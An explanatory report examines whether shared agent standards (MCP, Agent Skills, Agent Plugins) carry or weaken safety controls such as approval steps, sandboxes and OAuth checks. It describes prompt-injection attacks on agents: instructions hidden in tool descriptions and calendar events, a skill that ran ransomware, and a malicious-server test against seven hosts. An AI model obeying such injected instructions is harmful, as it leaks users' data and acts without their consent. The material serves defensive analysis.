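# Do shared standards for AI agent tools spread safety controls or weaken them?

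## What are shared tool and skill standards, and what is a safety control?

An AI agent is a language model connected through software to tools that let it act as well as write. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that searches files, sends an email or deletes a record. Shared tool and skill standards are published formats that let agents from different companies use the same tools and written instructions. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

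MCP connects two kinds of program. The *host* is the AI application that a person or company runs, such as ChatGPT, Claude or a code editor with an assistant in it. It links the model to tools and controls what the model may do with them. Some specifications call it the client. The *tool server* is a program that offers tools to hosts. It may run on the user's computer or remotely, and it usually groups the tools for one service. For example, a calendar server might have one tool for listing events and another for cancelling them.

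A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) explains that tool descriptions cover what a server can do but not how to handle a particular case, and that skills fill this gap. For example, a database server might offer a query tool, while a skill explains how one firm calculates its quarterly revenue and which tables are out of date. Since November 2026, a server can also deliver skills to Claude alongside its tools. Those skills update with the server, so an agent's instructions can change without the user installing anything.

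### Why a shared format spreads

Before MCP, developers had to write a custom connection for each new data source they wanted an AI application to reach. Anthropic introduced MCP to solve this problem (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Without a common format, connecting M hosts to N tools takes up to M × N separate integrations. With one, each host and each tool implements the format once, for a total of about M + N implementations. For 10 hosts and 200 tools, that means 210 implementations instead of up to 2,000 integrations. Adding an eleventh host would then take one more implementation instead of up to 200 more integrations.

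The figure of 2,000 is an upper limit, since nobody would have built most of those connections without a shared protocol. This matters for safety because the protocol leads people to build many additional connections, as well as making it easier to build the ones they would have built anyway.

The standard also has a network effect, becoming more valuable to each user as more others use it. Someone who writes a tool server can reach every host that supports MCP, and a company that adds MCP to its host gains access to every existing server at once. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, compare this with the early internet protocols, which also spread without a mandate because others were already using them.

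The same arithmetic applies to controls and to gaps in them. A good approval step in one host covers that host's use of all 200 tools. A control required in every implementation of the protocol would cover all 2,000 pairs, and a flaw in the protocol would affect all of them too.

### One tool call, step by step

Take a user who asks an assistant to remove old test accounts from a company database.

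1. The server lists its tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The host passes these descriptions to the model as text in its context, the material the model reads before it responds.
3. The model picks a tool, here one that deletes rows, and fills in the arguments. This is only a request, because the model cannot run the tool itself.
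4. The host allows or refuses the request. If it allows it, it sends the server a message with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The server acts. It deletes the rows, using whatever access to the database it holds.
6. The result returns to the host, which adds it to the model's context. The model then answers the user or requests another call.

In steps 2 and 6, the model reads text from an outside party, which can influence what the model does next. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) describes "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions to the model inside a tool's description. The text may also be advertising. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found 226 public servers that returned advertisements in their results, and the user learns that these are advertisements only if the model passes on the label.

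A *safety control* is any mechanism that limits, checks or records what an agent does with a tool. The main kinds apply at different points in the sequence.

| Control | Where it can sit | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Step 4, in the host; or step 5, if the server asks for confirmation | The deletion waits until a person allows or refuses it |
| Permission limit | Step 2, if the host withholds a tool from the model; step 4; or step 5, in the server's own access rights | The agent can read the accounts but cannot delete them |
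| Sandbox | Step 5, around the server or a skill's script | The code cannot reach other files or the network |
| Identity check | Between steps 4 and 5 | The server verifies whose authority the call carries |
| Log | Steps 4 to 6 | A record shows the request, the approval and the result |

Who operates a control matters as much as where it is located. The July 2026 version of MCP lets a server ask for confirmation in the middle of a call. According to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server replies that it needs input, and the host resends the original call with the answer attached. In the same post, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gave the examples of confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data. But the server receives only an answer, so it relies on the host to have asked a person.

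Permission limits can also sit outside both programs. Since July, each message has carried the tool's name in its outer header, so a company's network gateway can block a particular tool without reading the rest of the message. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a system in which an administrator authorises a connection once and staff inherit access through the company's own login service. This gives the company central control over who can use what, and employees no longer decide individually whether to connect.

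Sandboxes matter most for servers that run on the user's own machine because, as Kraishan points out, such code has access to the user's credentials, files and network. A sandbox can also cover only part of what a server does. One MCP extension lets servers supply small interactive interfaces, which hosts display in a sandboxed frame, according to the Model Context Protocol project's notes on the July release candidate. The frame restricts the interface but not what the server's tools do elsewhere.

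A *capability declaration* is a statement by a tool or skill of what it does or needs. It limits an agent only if some program enforces it, so it is not a control by itself. MCP, for instance, lets a server label a tool as read-only, but the label is optional and nothing guarantees that it is true. When Pouryousef and colleagues selected tools they could safely call, they used the label for 303,665 of them. For another 159,886, they had to go by whether the tool's name contained a verb such as "read".

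Much also depends on the *default*, which is what a product does when the user or developer changes nothing. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study of public MCP tools, Stein (2026) observes that an agent's autonomy comes from how its system is configured, not from which tools it has. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has default permissions and a mode that skips them, so the same tools on the same server require approval in one setting but not in the other.

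### From ChatGPT plugins to Agent Plugins

OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins, an early attempt to connect a chatbot to outside services, in March 2023. It ran the catalogue itself and closed the programme in April 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) recounts that David Soria Parra proposed an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic, in summer 2024. Anthropic published the protocol, MCP, on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. In March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic's direct rival, adopted MCP across its products.

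Anthropic also developed Agent Skills, which it introduced in October 2025 and published as an open specification in December. That same month, it gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block supplied the founding projects, and the top-tier members at launch included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

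By then developers could reuse a skill or a server in many hosts, but they still had to package it separately for each one. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes developers maintaining a different manifest (a file describing the package) for every product, even though the skill and the server stayed the same. This was the M × N problem again, this time in packaging. Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026, replaces those manifests with a single format that bundles skills and server settings. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the web hosting company Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, published it. Google joined them as a maintainer the same day, as Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) reported in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*. Anthropic, where both of the bundled formats began, was not among these companies.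 The format also does not belong to the foundation that houses MCP. Kirschner (2026), writing for the format's steering committee in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, calls it independently governed.

Counts of MCP servers vary with what is included. The foundation reported more than 10,000 published servers in December 2025. Stein started from 73,338 candidates in February 2026 and kept 19,388 servers, with 177,436 tools, after removing duplicates, unrated projects and servers without clearly described tools. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers in August in the official MCP registry, a catalogue where anyone can publish one.

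The largest and most recent count comes from Pouryousef and colleagues, who contacted 332,130 internet addresses on 12 November 2026. They found 98,542 servers that offered at least one tool to anyone who asked. These servers offered 1,179,788 tools in total, counting a tool once for each server that offered it. Another 159,724 addresses required credentials, so the true total is probably higher. These studies differed too much in what they counted for their figures to be used to measure growth.

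Use has clearly grown, though. Developers build MCP into their products with software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of ready-made code. Monthly downloads of the MCP SDKs rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later, Soria Parra and Delimarsky report. Downloads are a loose measure because automated systems install the same package repeatedly. Calls are a better measure, and MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Stein found that tools that take action, rather than read or analyse data, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

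Most people see only a small part of this supply. Claude's directory listed just over 950 servers in July 2026. A host's choice of what to list is a kind of permission limit, at least for users who never look beyond the directory.

### Carry, erode or neither

A standard *carries* a control if products gain the control by adopting the standard. Evidence of this would be, for example, a product that had no approval step before adopting MCP and gained one because the specification required it or the SDK supplied it. Finding approval steps in many MCP hosts would not be enough, since their makers might have built them anyway.

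A standard *erodes* a control if adopting the standard leaves products less protected than they would otherwise have been. For example, a host company might write five connections by hand and make its agent ask for approval before every change. After the company adopts MCP, its users connect dozens of servers, the approval requests become a nuisance, and the company turns them off by default. The standard has eroded the control if the company would have kept the requests on without it.

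The proviso is hard to apply because, without MCP, the same company might have written fifty connections in a hurry, or let the model run commands directly on the user's computer. Comparing products before and after adoption is not enough to settle this, because agents were taking on more consequential work over the same period regardless of format. A more informative study would compare how a host treats MCP tools with how it treats its own built-in ones, or compare similar products that did and did not adopt the standard.

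Erosion is also different from growth in use. A standard that spreads capability can increase total harm while leaving every control unchanged. If one call in a million goes badly wrong and the number of calls rises 98-fold, so does the number of bad outcomes.

The third possibility is that the standard is *neutral* and safety controls depend on each product. This is plausible because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, companies implementing a protocol such as MCP can deviate from its specification. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* also describes a deliberately small format that leaves installation, distribution and policy to each host. If the standard is neutral, hosts that support it should differ in their controls about as much as they would have without it. A neutral standard could still lead to harm, because the defaults of the few hosts with the most users would determine the controls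 most people get.

The effect of a shared protocol may differ between controls, and identity checks should spread more easily than approval steps. An identity check takes place in the messages between host and server, so both have to use the same form, and a host that implements it incorrectly may fail to connect. An approval step happens inside the host, where the server can't detect it, so a host that omits it will still work with every server.

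## Which controls do the standards require, and which do they leave to each product?

MCP's specification marks its rules with words in capitals. A product has to follow every MUST to conform, may depart from a SHOULD for a good reason, and can choose freely where the text has MAY or OPTIONAL. Breaking a rule has practical consequences only if the program at the other end detects it.

Few rules apply to every product. The 28 July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol requires every implementation to support the message format, version negotiation and the basic patterns of request and reply (*Overview*, 2026). Everything else, including tools and authorisation, is optional. Agent Skills sets even fewer rules for hosts, because it defines a folder rather than an exchange of messages. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a convention that "specifies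 no runtime, API or service". Agent Plugins 1.0 defines only the package around the other two.

| Control | MCP, July 2026 | Agent Skills | Agent Plugins 1.0 | Can a host ignore it and still interoperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User consent | Recommended | No rule | Left to the host | Yes, unless a server insists on a confirmation that the host cannot handle |
| Permission limits | Required of servers, recommended for hosts | Optional field (`allowed-tools`) | Left to the host | Yes for the host's own limits, no for the server's |
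| Sandboxing | Not required for local servers | No rule | Left to the host | Yes |
| Authentication | Optional, with strict rules for products that adopt it | No rule | MCP's rules apply to bundled servers | Not with a server that demands a token |
| Publisher identity | Optional name, which nobody verifies | No dedicated field | Left to the host | Yes |
| Signatures | No rule for tools or servers | No dedicated field | Left to the host | Yes |
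| Logging | Recommended for hosts | No rule | No rule | Yes |

### Consent, permission limits and sandboxing

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Hosts SHOULD show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. They SHOULD also show the user a call's arguments before sending it, so that the user can check them for private data. Because these are recommendations, a host that never asks for confirmation does not break a requirement.

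The previous version's overview contained a stronger sentence: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" (Model Context Protocol (2025)). But the "must" was in lower case, and the same page stated that MCP could not enforce the principle at the protocol level. The capitalized guidance was that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications.

The July version does give servers some leverage. Each request lists what the host can do, such as put a server's question to the user. If a server needs that ability and the host has not declared it, the server MUST return an error. A developer can therefore write a deployment server that refuses to deploy for any host that does not declare that it can ask the user for confirmation. A dishonest or careless host could still declare the ability and answer on the user's behalf.

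The specification's strictest requirements for permission limits apply to servers, which MUST validate inputs, limit the rate of calls, sanitize their outputs and have "proper access controls". The specification doesn't define "proper", and a host cannot inspect a remote server to check its controls. But any access limit a server enforces applies in every host that connects to it. A server may also show different tools to different callers, so that someone with read-only credentials never sees the tool for deleting records.

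Hosts have no matching duty to limit what servers can offer the model. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, writes that MCP does not specify which servers a host may use, how sensitive the data sent to each may be, or which of a server's tools are allowed, and does not require any record of these decisions. The typical host shows the model every tool a server lists, including tools the server adds later. Metere, who works for a company whose product fills these gaps, has a reason to stress them. Still, the specification does allow the list of tools to change, and it leaves the host to decide how to handle additions.

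The protocol also does not require hosts to isolate a server that runs on the user's machine, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Servers' interactive interfaces run in a sandboxed frame, and actions that start there go through the same consent and audit path as an ordinary tool call, according to the Model Context Protocol notes on the release candidate. If a host has no approval step for ordinary tool calls, it has none for these actions either.

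### Authentication and identity

MCP's authentication rules build on OAuth, the system behind the screens that ask users whether one application may access their account in another. The user approves access on a page run by an *authorisation server*, which gives the host a temporary code. The host exchanges this code for a token and sends the token with each request to the tool server. A token has *scopes*, which are permissions such as reading or writing files.

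Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), products that communicate over the web SHOULD follow the specification, while servers that run as local programs SHOULD NOT and instead take their credentials from the computer's own settings. A host and server may also agree on their own method. A week before the release, Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) described the candidate version as requiring OAuth 2.1, but the final text makes authorisation OPTIONAL.

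The rules are strict for products that do adopt them. When a host requests a token, it MUST name the server the token is for. The server MUST check that the token was meant for it, and it MUST NOT accept or pass on any other token. Otherwise, a malicious server could use the token a user had given it to get into that user's account elsewhere.

The July version tightened this system in several ways. The main security change deals with a "mix-up" attack, which is possible because one host may work with many authorisation servers. A malicious authorisation server can trick the host into handing over a code that an honest one issued. The defence has three steps:

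1. Before sending the user to sign in, the host records the identity of the authorisation server it has chosen.
2. When the user returns with a code, the host looks for the issuer's identity in the reply.
3. If the two differ, the host rejects the reply and does not send the code anywhere.

Hosts MUST make this comparison whenever the reply names an issuer, but authorisation servers only SHOULD include the name. If a server omits it and has never advertised support for it, the host continues without the check. The specification's maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

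A second change ties a host's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, and the host MUST NOT reuse them with another. The maintainers also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a host register itself on first contact. Attackers can exploit it in some proxy servers to get around user consent (Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*). The preferred replacement identifies the host by a web address where a description of the host is published. An authorisation server can then link the host to whoever controls the web domain.

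Another change affects agents that need more access partway through a task. If the server responds that the token lacks a scope, the host can request a broader token. The host now requests the new scope together with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. This avoids repeated sign-ins, but permissions tend to accumulate. If an agent needed write access once, the host will request it again the next time the agent needs another scope.

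*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) finds nothing fundamentally new in these refinements, since each applies established OAuth practice. MCP could adopt detailed authentication rules because the OAuth community had already written and tested them, but no comparable rules existed for approval steps in AI agents.

Servers can enforce only some of the MUST requirements for authentication. If a host sends no token, or one meant for another server, the server returns an error and the host's developers have to fix the problem. But the host itself compares issuers, and a host that skips this check will sign users in normally and fail only when someone attacks. Identity checks should therefore spread more easily than approval steps only where the other side can detect that a check is missing.

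None of this lets the host identify who made a tool server. Hosts and servers can name themselves in their messages, but the protocol does not verify these names, and products SHOULD NOT use them for security decisions. Two servers can have the same name. An encrypted web connection confirms that the host reached a particular address, but Metere notes that an attacker can get a valid certificate for their own domain.

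### Signatures and logs

A digital signature would let a host confirm who published a tool or skill and that nobody had altered it since. MCP does not require one for servers or their tool descriptions. Agent Skills has no signature field. It limits a skill's header to six fields (name, description, licence, compatibility, allowed tools and metadata), and Kassis and colleagues note that any other top-level field is an error. A publisher could put a signature in the metadata, but hosts would have no shared rule for checking it.

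The lack of signatures matters because skills can change after installation. Li and colleagues explain that a user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its contents. If someone takes over the publisher's account and rewrites the instructions, the user's approval will still apply. Some registries now scan and sign skills, but publishers and users don't have to use those registries.

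Hosts SHOULD record tool use for audit. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version deprecated Logging, a feature that let servers send diagnostic messages to hosts. This did not remove an audit requirement, and developers can use OpenTelemetry, an existing standard for monitoring software, in place of the feature. The same version sets out how requests carry OpenTelemetry's tracking identifiers, which can help a company follow one request through several systems. Hosts are still not required to record whether a person approved a call.

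### Tool annotations

The read-only label is one of four behavioural labels, called annotations, that a server can attach to each tool. The others indicate whether the tool's changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. All four are optional. If they are missing, a host should assume by default that a tool can change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. Many servers omit the labels, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a March post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026).

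The server labels itself, so its labels may be false. When developers first discussed the idea, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a label it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore every label from an untrusted server. The developers compromised by calling all the labels hints and requiring hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

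This is one of the few safety rules for hosts stated as a MUST, but each host decides which servers count as trusted. According to the post, most hosts treat a server as trusted once it is installed. Such a host trusts the labels of every installed server, so the rule excludes almost no labels.

Hosts use annotations most often to decide whether to prompt the user before a tool call. If a server wrongly labels a tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly labels a tool as read-only, the host may skip a prompt that the user needed. A host that asks before every call and then starts skipping prompts for "read-only" tools therefore becomes more exposed to dishonest servers. It may still protect its users better overall if they had been approving every prompt without reading it.

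Even accurate labels leave out some dangers, because risk depends on the combination of tools an agent has. The developer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers demonstrated the problem with a calendar server and a tool for running code. They hid instructions in the description of a calendar event, and the agent could act on them because it could also run code. MCP makes it easy to connect tools from several servers, but a label on one tool doesn't describe the others in the session.

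Hosts had also made little use of annotations by March 2026. None let users filter tools by them or showed them in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

### Does allowed-tools restrict a skill or pre-approve its tools?

The Agent Skills specification labels the `allowed-tools` field in a skill's header as experimental and warns that support may vary, although the field looks like a permission limit. The specification's example, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, covers commands that use git and jq, along with reading files. Simon Willison, who quoted this entry, found the specification "heavily under-specified" when it appeared in December 2025.

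"Allowed" could mean that the field restricts the skill to the listed tools. It could also mean that the field pre-approves them, so that they run without an approval step while other tools remain available under the host's usual rules. Suppose a skill with the example value tells the agent to delete a folder using a command that isn't listed. A restriction would block the command, but pre-approval would leave it to the host's normal settings. If the skill instead used git to overwrite a shared copy of the code, pre-approval would remove a prompt that the user might otherwise have seen, so the skill's author would be deciding which approval steps to remove.

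Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use. This suggests that the field pre-approves the listed tools, although a host could also use the check to refuse any tool not on the list. Anthropic's Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents, does not read the field, and the agent gets whatever tools the developer's application grants. Anthropic created the format, yet two of its products treat the field differently, and the specification does not require hosts to handle it in any particular way. A user who reads a skill's header before installing it cannot tell what limit, if any, will apply.

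### What Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves to each host

Agent Plugins 1.0 specifies a manifest, fixed locations for skills and server settings, rules for checking the package and handling faulty parts, and a way to write file paths that work across products. Kirschner also lists what it leaves to each host:

- installation, updates, registries and marketplaces
- permissions, approval steps, sandboxing and the user interface
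- publisher identity, provenance (the record of where a package came from), signatures and an organisation's own policies.

The package can also include folders for features that only one host supports, such as hooks, which are scripts that a host runs automatically at set points. Other hosts ignore these folders. The shared format excludes hooks because, according to Kirschner, they do not yet have a consistent meaning or security model across products.

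A plugin can keep its capabilities but lose its controls when it is opened in another host. Suppose a company packages its deployment tools, a skill and a server, with a hook that blocks software releases outside office hours. A colleague then opens the package in a different host. Under the standard, the skill and the server load but the hook does not, so the agent can now deploy at midnight.

### Did security decline after ChatGPT plugins?

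Li and colleagues compare ChatGPT plugins, MCP and Agent Skills and conclude that security has regressed. They separate properties that the specification sets for every product from those that each product decides. They base their ratings on published specifications and documentation, not tests. "Prevented" means the design rules out a danger, and "partly exposed" means protection depends on the host behaving correctly. "Exposed" means nothing enforces a limit, and "critically exposed" means the design makes the danger worse, for example by hiding it.

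| Property | Decided by | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of instructions | Specification | Prevented | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| Separation of instructions from data | Specification | Prevented | Partly exposed | Critically exposed |
| Capability declaration | Specification | Prevented | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| Scope and duration of approval | Specification | Prevented | Exposed | Critically exposed |
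| Where code runs | Product | Prevented | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly exposed to exposed |
| Isolation of code | Product | Prevented | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly exposed to critically exposed |
| Breadth of access | Product | Prevented | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly exposed to critically exposed |
| Review before publication | Distribution | Prevented | Exposed | Exposed |

Separating the controls a standard requires from those it leaves to each product shows which criticisms apply to the format and which to a product. For example, the same skill runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API, but in Claude Code it runs with the user's full local access unless the user turns on isolation. The claim that "skills are not sandboxed" is therefore true only of some deployments.

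The comparison with ChatGPT plugins is harder to interpret because the ratings describe plugins as they worked in ChatGPT, where OpenAI also ran the catalogue. They do not show what the plugin format alone would have guaranteed in another company's product. OpenAI chose to review plugins before publishing them in its store, and a company could review MCP servers in the same way. A remote MCP server in a curated directory would be a closer match for a plugin. Like a plugin's, its code runs on the provider's computers, so the two differ much less in where code runs and how well it is isolated.

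Some of the gap between plugins and MCP may also come from uneven scoring. Li and colleagues mark MCP down on separating instructions from data because tool results enter the model's context as text. But a model also had to read plugin replies, which could contain hostile instructions. They also mark MCP down because its tool descriptions do not show what a server does internally. A plugin's manifest listed the operations ChatGPT could request but did not control what the provider's computers did afterwards.

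Li and colleagues attribute the low use of plugins partly to the constraints behind their good ratings. Developers had to write a formal description of an online service, and plugins could not express a long procedure. A mechanism that few people use also attracts fewer attackers, so a shortage of known incidents would be weak evidence that its design is safe. The ratings do not depend on incidents, so low use does not refute them. But it weakens any inference that people would be safer today with plugins, because many would have looked for a less restricted way to do the same work.

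The case that safety controls have weakened is much stronger for Agent Skills. A plugin could request only the operations in its manifest. A skill is a set of free-form instructions that may direct the agent to use anything it can access. It need not declare which files it reads or which addresses it contacts. A user's approval of a skill can also last indefinitely. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated a skill that ran ransomware after the user approved it once, with no further prompts. Central review might catch some skills like this, but it would not give a host a list of permitted actions to enforce.

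### One deployment plugin in two hosts

Kirschner's example of a plugin is a deployment assistant, which helps a company release new versions of its software. It has a skill explaining the procedure, a script that runs checks beforehand, and a server with tools for deploying, checking the system's health and undoing a release. Two hosts could both load this plugin correctly but apply different controls. Host A might ask the user before each tool call and run scripts in a sandbox without access to the user's credentials or to unfamiliar internet addresses, while Host B does neither.

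An engineer asks each host to deploy a new version to the test system, and the model mistakenly enters the live system as the target instead. Host A displays the call with its arguments before sending it, so the engineer has a chance to notice the mistake, while Host B sends the call immediately.

Suppose an attacker takes over the publisher's account and adds a line to the script that copies the engineer's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model receives only the script's output, not its code, so it is unlikely to detect the change in either host. Host A's approval step probably fails too, because a request to run the usual checks looks normal. Host A's sandbox still stops the theft, because the script cannot read the credentials or reach the address. In Host B, the script has the engineer's access, so the theft succeeds.

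The server rejects the mistaken deployment from both hosts if the engineer's token covers only the test system. It could also ask for confirmation before touching the live system, but the result would depend on the host. Host A would show the question to the engineer. If Host B had not declared that it could ask questions, it would get an error and the deployment would not happen. If it had declared the ability but answered "yes" automatically, the deployment would go ahead.

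Host A's caution may lead the engineer to stop reading prompts, because a procedure with one status check, one deployment and ten health checks produces twelve of them. Host A could use annotations to skip the prompts for the eleven calls that only read data, leaving one for the deployment. This would help if the server were honest, but a compromised server could label the deployment tool read-only as well.

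### How narrow should a standard be?

There are good reasons not to require Host A's design everywhere, because hosts have different users and purposes. A chat application can ask a person before each action, but an agent that tests code overnight may have nobody to ask. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations describes developers of autonomous agents who find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, and businesses that want more detailed labels. Requiring a person to approve every call would suit neither group well.

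Early rules may also be wrong. The July version deprecated Roots, a feature that let hosts tell servers which folders to work in. Jaiswal explains that it relied on assumptions about local files that did not hold for remote servers. Deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, so mistakes take time to remove. A commentary from the Agentic AI Foundation welcomes the deprecations, arguing that MCP works best when it defines the exchange between host and server and leaves other matters to systems that already handle them. Similarly, the maintainers of Agent Plugins want evidence that several hosts need a feature, and will give it the same meaning, before they standardise it.

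The argument for leaving a control out of a standard is most convincing when another system already provides that control. OAuth can handle access to a remote service, and OpenTelemetry can carry monitoring data. No equally established shared system exists for approval steps, sandbox settings for skills or checks on a plugin's publisher. If a standard leaves these out, each host designs its own, and a plugin's author cannot know which protections users will have.

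A standard could also require each skill to list the files and internet addresses it needs, while letting each host decide whether to ask, block or allow. Hosts can build sandboxes on their own, but they cannot easily get thousands of authors to describe their skills in the same way. Li and colleagues argue that without a binding declaration, nobody can check whether a host's sandbox is adequate, because skill authors never had to state what their skills needed. For example, if the deployment script normally contacts the company's cloud provider, Host A needs that address to allow it and block the attacker's.

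## Do the controls spread in practice?

Most MCP hosts use code supplied by the protocol's maintainers, but most lack an approval step for tool calls. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the source code of 1,723 open-source hosts and found that 81.1% used an official SDK to connect to tool servers, while only 37.2% had a step that held a tool call until a person allowed it.

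### What open-source hosts do

Majeed and colleagues ran 46 searches for hosts on the code-sharing site GitHub, the last in June 2026. They dropped very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, which users give to projects they like. A language model then separated hosts from servers, SDKs and documentation. They read 50 hosts by hand to work out their categories, and had a smaller model label the full set from the most relevant files in each project. When they checked 30 more hosts by hand, 96.5% of the smaller model's labels were right.

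| Feature | Share of hosts | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| Official SDK | 81.1% | The host uses MCP's ready-made code to communicate with servers |
| Log | 90.8% | The host records at least part of its connections or tool calls by default |
| On/off control | 77.2% | The host checks a user's setting before it uses a server or tool |
| Approval step | 37.2% | The call waits until a person allows or refuses it |
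| Neither on/off control nor approval step | 20.0% | The model can run any tool on any connected server |

The most common combination, found in 40.0% of hosts, was a log and an on/off control but no approval step. Users of these hosts choose which tools to enable, and the model can then call those tools at any time. Another 32.3% of hosts had all three controls, and 3.5% had none.

These shares count every project equally, so a hobby project with ten stars has as much weight as one with a million users. The sample also excludes closed-source products such as ChatGPT. The figures are therefore better evidence of developers' habits than of the protection a typical person gets.

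The 37.2% figure could also understate or overstate how many assistants ask users for approval. Nearly a third of the projects were tools for testing AI systems, or infrastructure that passes messages between other programs, rather than assistants for end users, so there may be nobody to ask. Even if every approval step in the sample belonged to an assistant, only about 54% of assistants would have one. On the other hand, the label shows only that the code contains an approval step, not that people keep using it. The host 5ire, for example, lets a user choose to always allow a tool, and then stops asking about it.

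### Does the shared code explain the gap?

The SDKs handle messages and connections, but the host's developer decides what happens before a tool call. Majeed and colleagues describe two hosts whose developers chose differently. NextChat uses the official SDK, passes the model's request straight to the server and only logs it. ChatMCP's developers wrote their own connection code instead of using the SDK, yet their host shows a dialog before each call, which the user must accept or cancel, and has a switch for every server and tool.

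Most hosts (85.2%) keep their list of tool servers in a file, but MCP does not specify the file's name. Only 30.7% of those hosts use the most common name, `mcp.json`. Security scanners therefore cannot rely on a fixed file name to find the servers a program depends on, as they do in older software ecosystems, where the package manager sets the name.

Developers seem to accept what the SDK provides and differ on everything else. If so, a small change to the SDK could have a large effect. For example, if its function for calling a tool did not run until the developer supplied an approval step or explicitly declined to, the developers of all 1,386 SDK-based hosts would have had to make that choice.

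But logs and on/off controls don't fit this explanation well. Most hosts have both, although MCP only recommends logs and doesn't require on/off controls. Developers have other reasons to add them, since logs help them find bugs and on/off controls let users clear away tools they don't need. An approval step interrupts the user each time it runs, and it may be rare because people dislike it. If so, many developers would turn off an SDK's approval step as soon as they could.

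Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations. The first would compare approval rates in the SDK-based hosts with those in the 324 that wrote their own connection code. Majeed and colleagues report SDK use and approval steps separately, so their published results do not show whether the two are related. The second would compare approval steps for each host's MCP tools with those for its earlier tools. Public code projects usually keep a history of every change, so a researcher could check whether an existing approval step also covered the new tools. Without such a comparison, the survey cannot show that MCP spread or weakened approval steps.

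### Seven hosts and one malicious server

Source code can show that a control exists, but not whether it stops an attack. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested this by connecting seven hosts to a malicious server (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). The server's tool descriptions contained four kinds of hidden instructions: to read private files, to record the user's other tool calls, to show a deceptive link, and to run code from an outside address. The researchers made a harmless request each time and watched what happened.

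A result counted as "safe" if the host or its model prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected. Of the 28 combinations of host and attack, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe.

| Host | Model in the test | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
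| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

These versions are now a year old, so the scores are no guide to which host is safest today, but the test still shows where the protection came from.

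Huang and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. They argue this because the same model gave different results in different hosts. However, the three hosts that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 all had the same score. The host made some difference, since these three had partial results on different attacks. But the hosts that scored much worse, Langflow and Cursor, were running other models or a mixture of models. To find out which matters more, someone would have to run several models in each host.

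The model also provided much of the protection. Huang and colleagues attribute at least seven of the 16 safe results to its refusals to read private files (in three hosts) or download outside code (in four). Two more results were safe because the hosts run in a text terminal, where the deceptive link could not appear. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content at all, and the other two checked only partially.

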